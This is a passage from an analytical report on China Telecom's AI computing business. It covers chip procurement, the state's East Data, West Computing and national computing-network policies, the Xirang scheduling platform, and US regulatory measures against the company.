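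Forty thousand accelerators as fast as the 910C would add about 32 EFLOPS. China Broadnet, another state company, budgeted about RMB720 million in a tender for at least 0.435 EFLOPS in the 16-bit format. At that price, China Telecom's maximum would buy only about 16 EFLOPS. The order could therefore increase the company's mid-2026 capacity by between about a fifth and almost a half.

### Imported chips

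The clearest evidence of foreign AI hardware is a tender for 2023 and 2024. China Telecom sought 4,175 AI servers, of which 47.35% were domestic, according to 神州鲲泰, a Chinese company that makes servers with Huawei processors. The other 2,200 or so would contain roughly 17,600 accelerators if each had eight.

Nvidia probably made most of those accelerators. The same tender included 1,182 switches for InfiniBand, a fast networking technology that Nvidia dominates and often sells alongside its GPUs. But 神州鲲泰 does not identify the maker of the foreign chips, and a tender shows what a company planned to buy, not what is still running years later.

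Since then, China Telecom has moved further towards domestic suppliers. Domestic machines made up nearly 20% of its server tender in 2020, 26.7% in 2021 and 67.5% in the 2024–2025 tender for 156,000 servers, according to 神州鲲泰, which benefits from the trend and has a reason to publicise it. These percentages do not measure the Chinese share of AI capacity, because they count servers, most of which may be for general computing.

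The June 2026 tender fits the same pattern. The leading bid for one of its two lots was RMB8.15 billion, about 71% of the total of the leading bids for both lots. Three of the six companies shortlisted for that lot also won parts of China Mobile's October order, which 智东西 says went to makers of domestic computing equipment.

US and Chinese policies both discourage new chip imports. US export controls restrict sales of advanced accelerators to China, and a rule introduced in November 2026 addresses remote access to such chips in other countries. China has instructed state-funded data centres to avoid foreign chips. The number of imported accelerators China Telecom already has can't be inferred from these policies.

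### Stakes in chip makers

China Telecom has also invested in Moore Threads and MetaX, two Chinese companies that design GPUs. Its results do not show the size of either stake or how many of the two companies' chips it uses. The investments give it a financial interest in alternatives to Huawei, whose chips and software its main AI models depend on. They could also create a conflict of interest if it chooses between suppliers while owning part of one.

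## What does the Chinese state ask of it, and how have other governments responded?

The Chinese state wants China Telecom to build data centres in chosen regions, connect them to a national network and share the capacity widely, including with other state companies. China Telecom has built much of this network, but there is little independent evidence of how much work moves across it. US regulators have treated this state control as a security risk and pushed the company out of the US telephone business. Those measures have had little direct effect on its cloud in China.

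### East Data, West Computing

China launched "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算) in 2022 to move data centres towards regions with cheaper land and plentiful renewable power. The programme has eight hub regions. Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area and Chengdu–Chongqing have many customers nearby. Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia mainly supply computing to other places.

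Five central agencies added targets for the end of 2025. The hubs were to receive at least 60% of China's new computing power, and new data centres there were to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. In demonstration areas, data was to travel between hubs in about 20 milliseconds.

China Telecom reports results that fit two of these targets. Its 2025 results put the delay on the backbone cables connecting the eight hubs at less than 12 milliseconds, without specifying whether that is one way or a round trip. Its 2026 interim results put the renewable share at its new hub data centres above 80%, helped by a direct power supply project in Ningxia. The company has also set up national storage centres in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, with smaller sites in all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China.

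The policy guides where companies build, but how much the state pays is less clear. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's (2026) report on AI computing services gives investment totals for American and European programmes but none for the Chinese ones. China Telecom presumably pays for most of its building from its own capital budget.

### The national network and the new five-year plan

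The next step is a "national integrated computing network" (全国一体化算力网), in which customers could find and use machines belonging to many owners. The industry ministry's 2025 action plan calls for common standards and identifiers by 2026, and for links between the public capacity of China's leading computing companies. The target is to connect nearly all public computing power by 2028. Regional and industry platforms would connect to a single national platform.

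China Telecom's main contribution is Xirang. The company has helped 14 regional and 48 industry nodes apply to join the national system, according to the promotional article *中国电信亮相MWC26上海* (2026). The article does not report how many applications succeeded.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls for "standardised and scalable" AI cloud services, as quoted in the academy's cloud industry report. The plan also calls for closer joint work on models, chips, clouds and applications. The 2026 Government Work Report, the premier's annual policy statement, supports developing "public cloud". The Chinese term it uses, 公共云, suggests a public utility, whereas the usual term, 公有云, means a shared cloud. The academy compares public cloud to the electricity grid, which saves each factory from building its own power station.

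The passages that the academy quotes set no quota or budget. China Telecom's closest product is TokenHub, which offers 142 AI models and charges by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The company has a commercial reason to sell such services anyway, so it is hard to tell how much effect the policy has had.

### How Xirang handles a job

China Telecom publishes few details of Xirang's internal design, but the academy explains how such scheduling platforms work. In one case it describes, a platform run for the city of Shenzhen, in the east, found computing power in Guizhou, in the west, for 奇点实验室. This start-up, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's incubator, used the computing power to train a large model. Tianyi Cloud supplied the diagram of the platform, which suggests that it built the platform or helped to run it, although the academy does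 not mention Xirang in this case.

The academy does not give the size of the job. Suppose that it needed 10 terabytes of data and 64 accelerators for 100 hours.

1. **Registration.** The Guizhou data centre receives an identifier, similar to a web address, that records its location, chips and network route. A gateway connects the site's own systems to the platform and passes requests between them.
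2. **Matching.** The start-up submits its requirements, and the scheduler compares sites by speed, price, location and network connection. It must also find a chip that can run the start-up's software. The Shenzhen platform can search more than 130 pools of machines across China.
3. **Moving the data.** The hubs have 400-gigabit links, according to 李's promotional article *算力调度、智能传输、星辰大模型* (2026). If the job had a whole link to itself, 10 terabytes would take 200 seconds. Over a one-gigabit office line it would take about 22 hours, so the customer's own connection could be the slowest part of the trip.
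4. **Charging.** The platform counts "card-hours", one accelerator working for one hour. This job would use 6,400. Other services charge for each finished task or token.

The amount of computing in a card-hour depends on the chip, so a low price per card-hour may just reflect a slow one. At the usual ratings, an hour on Huawei's Ascend 910C provides about two and a half times as many operations as an hour on the older 910B.

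Site owners can also connect to a platform to different degrees. In Sichuan, China Mobile first let a provincial platform monitor its machines, and then let customers book some of them. A site that is only monitored could add to a platform's "accessed" capacity without being able to run outside jobs.

### Which work can travel

Training suits distant data centres because, once the data has arrived, most of the traffic stays inside one site. Film rendering and scientific simulations can also tolerate delays. Cloud gaming usually needs delays under 20 milliseconds, and the trip between hubs could take more than half of that. Factory cameras that must spot a defect within 10 milliseconds need a computer nearby. But chatbot users will hardly notice an extra 12 milliseconds in an answer that takes several seconds.

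Splitting one training run between distant sites is much harder than sending the whole run to one of them, because the accelerators must keep exchanging results. China Telecom and Huawei cut the delay to 1.1 milliseconds in a trial over roughly 100 kilometres. Light in a fibre takes about one millisecond to travel that distance and back, so better equipment could not reduce the delay much further. Shenzhen and Guizhou's capital are about 900 kilometres apart, so a round trip takes at least nine milliseconds.

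The future of the western sites thus depends partly on whether customers run training or inference. The academy writes that training makes up more than 70% of current demand and that inference will eventually take over that share. But it cites in a footnote an IDC forecast that inference would already account for 72.6% of China's AI computing in 2025. If IDC is right, demand has already shifted to inference, which often benefits from nearby machines.

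### How much customers use it

李 reports that Xirang's network works with 12 leading Chinese AI chips, has reached 21 provinces and cities, and serves 12 companies owned by the central government, including the oil companies Sinopec and CNOOC and the travel technology company TravelSky. China Telecom puts the number of chip types at more than 20, possibly because it includes foreign chips or counts versions of the same design separately.

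These figures show where Xirang is available, but not how much customers use it. A company could count as served after one small trial. The article also quotes a visitor to China Telecom's exhibition stand who liked being able to use one platform instead of dealing with several cloud companies, but it does not name the visitor or their company.

The Shenzhen case is better evidence because it names users. The platform supplied computing for the start-up and for an AI system at the city's intermediate court. However, the academy gives no figures for jobs or card-hours, and its account seems to rely on older material from the operator. The report came out in April 2026 but still presents the platform's capacity at the end of 2025 as a forecast.

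Use of a similar service in Sichuan appears modest. China Mobile's section of the provincial marketplace offered more than 20 configurations but had attracted just over ten customers. For Xirang, the most useful figure would be the number of card-hours sold on machines that China Telecom does not own.

### What gets in the way

One obstacle is that programs written for one company's chips often need extensive changes before they run on another's, so an idle accelerator may be useless to a waiting customer. Even converted software can behave differently on new hardware, as China Telecom found with TeleChat. Developers are working on common layers between programs and chips, but some programs may still run poorly on chips that Xirang supports.

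Ownership also causes problems, because local governments and companies built many computing centres separately, with systems that could not exchange information. The academy reports that much good capacity in Hubei had not turned into useful services, while Shenzhen was short of AI computing. A scheduler can help with this mismatch, but only if owners let others book their machines and the network connections are fast enough.

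China Mobile, China Unicom and several provinces and cities also have their own schedulers. A cloud company has little reason to send customers to a competitor's platform, which may explain why the ministry wants common identifiers and rules instead of relying on Xirang alone.

Even when a job is matched with an available machine, it may use it poorly. The academy's cloud report puts typical utilisation below 40% for training jobs on about 1,000 accelerators, and estimates that better coordination between models, chips and clusters could raise it above 60%. That would provide about 50% more computing from the same machines.

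### Tasks from SASAC

SASAC also uses China Telecom to build shared infrastructure for the other central state companies. China Telecom reports that it led construction of a computing pool for these companies and a "trusted data space" where they can exchange data under agreed controls. The pool could save an oil company, for example, from buying accelerators it needs for only a few weeks a year. China Telecom does not report the pool's size or how much the other companies use it.

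It also leads a research consortium for cloud computing and a national base for original cloud technology. SASAC gave both a Grade A rating, according to China Telecom. The ratings show that the company met its supervisor's expectations, but SASAC also assigned the work, and the results do not include the grading criteria.

China Telecom took part in another state-backed project, Pengcheng Cloud Brain, which aimed to build a very large AI computing system with domestic technology at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and bring it into commercial use. The project won a first prize in China's 2025 national science and technology awards. China Telecom does not specify its own contribution, so the prize is weak evidence about the quality of Tianyi Cloud's technology.

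### Sharing scarce chips or building too early

This state role is arguably a sensible response to scarcity. China has limited access to the best foreign accelerators, and its own are spread among many owners. Shared pools and common standards could bring more of them into use, and a state carrier with cables to every province is well placed to connect them. The start-up that trained its model in Guizhou is a small example of this working.

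Officials' targets may instead lead companies to build more than customers need. China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, said in July 2026 that the company would build computing infrastructure "moderately ahead of demand" (适度超前), according to 钛媒体's *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：将适度超前建设算力基础设施* (2026). Some early building is unavoidable, because power connections and data centres take years. But AI chips lose value quickly, and a company that answers to the state may keep building after a private investor would have stopped.

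China's AI models processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024, according to official figures that the academy cites. ByteDance's Doubao models alone handled more than 120 trillion a day that month. The two counts may use different methods, but they suggest that most of the growth went to internet companies, which have their own data centres. None of the three carriers had published a comparable figure.

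China Telecom reports 94% utilisation, which suggests that idle capacity is not widespread, although the measure is undefined. The risk of overbuilding is probably greatest for older chips and remote sites, since the newest accelerators are scarce and customers can use them for many kinds of work. Utilisation figures for each hub would help test this.

### American restrictions

The best-documented foreign measures come from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications networks. In 2021 it revoked the licence that let China Telecom's American subsidiary provide domestic and international telecommunications services. The FCC found that the Chinese government could influence and control the subsidiary, and that the subsidiary's access to US networks created opportunities to monitor, disrupt or misroute communications. It also concluded that extra safeguards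 would not solve the problem, as the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026) recounts.

The subsidiary called the decision disappointing and went to court, arguing among other things that it deserved a fuller hearing. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in December 2022. Earlier that year, the FCC had added the subsidiary's services to its Covered List of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk.

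The FCC extended the ban to internet services in 2024 under its net neutrality rules, but another appeals court blocked those rules in 2025, according to a filing by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026).

In April 2026 the FCC proposed excluding the subsidiary's affiliates from the general permission that US rules give domestic carriers, which the 2021 decision had let them keep. The FCC also asked whether to stop American carriers from connecting their networks to those of listed companies. Such a ban could cover data centres and points of presence, the sites where networks meet, according to the law firm summary Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026). TLP's *FCC Publishes Domestic 214 Covered-List-Based Revocation NPRM in Federal Register* (2026) notes that the FCC also asked about exceptions for particular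 points of presence.

On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). Direct access lets a company obtain numbers without going through another carrier. *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the FCC's reasons included scam calls and national security, and that China has denied wrongdoing.

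In 2020 the US Defense Department put China Telecom's state parent on a list of companies it linked to the Chinese military. A presidential order then barred Americans from investing in the listed companies, and the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in China Telecom's shares in January 2021. The company unsuccessfully asked the exchange to reconsider.

None of these measures stops a customer in China from using Tianyi Cloud. The telephone licence did not cover rented computing, and the phone number ban mainly affects calling services, such as a cloud-based call centre that needs American numbers. A ban on connecting networks could matter more. A Chinese manufacturer's office in California, for example, might reach its files on Tianyi Cloud through a link between an American carrier and China Telecom. Without that link, the traffic would need another route, which could be slower or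 more expensive.

China Telecom runs 15 data centres and 259 network nodes internationally, according to *中国电信亮相MWC26上海*, which does not give the number in the United States. US controls on chip exports matter more to the company's much larger business inside China than any FCC decision.
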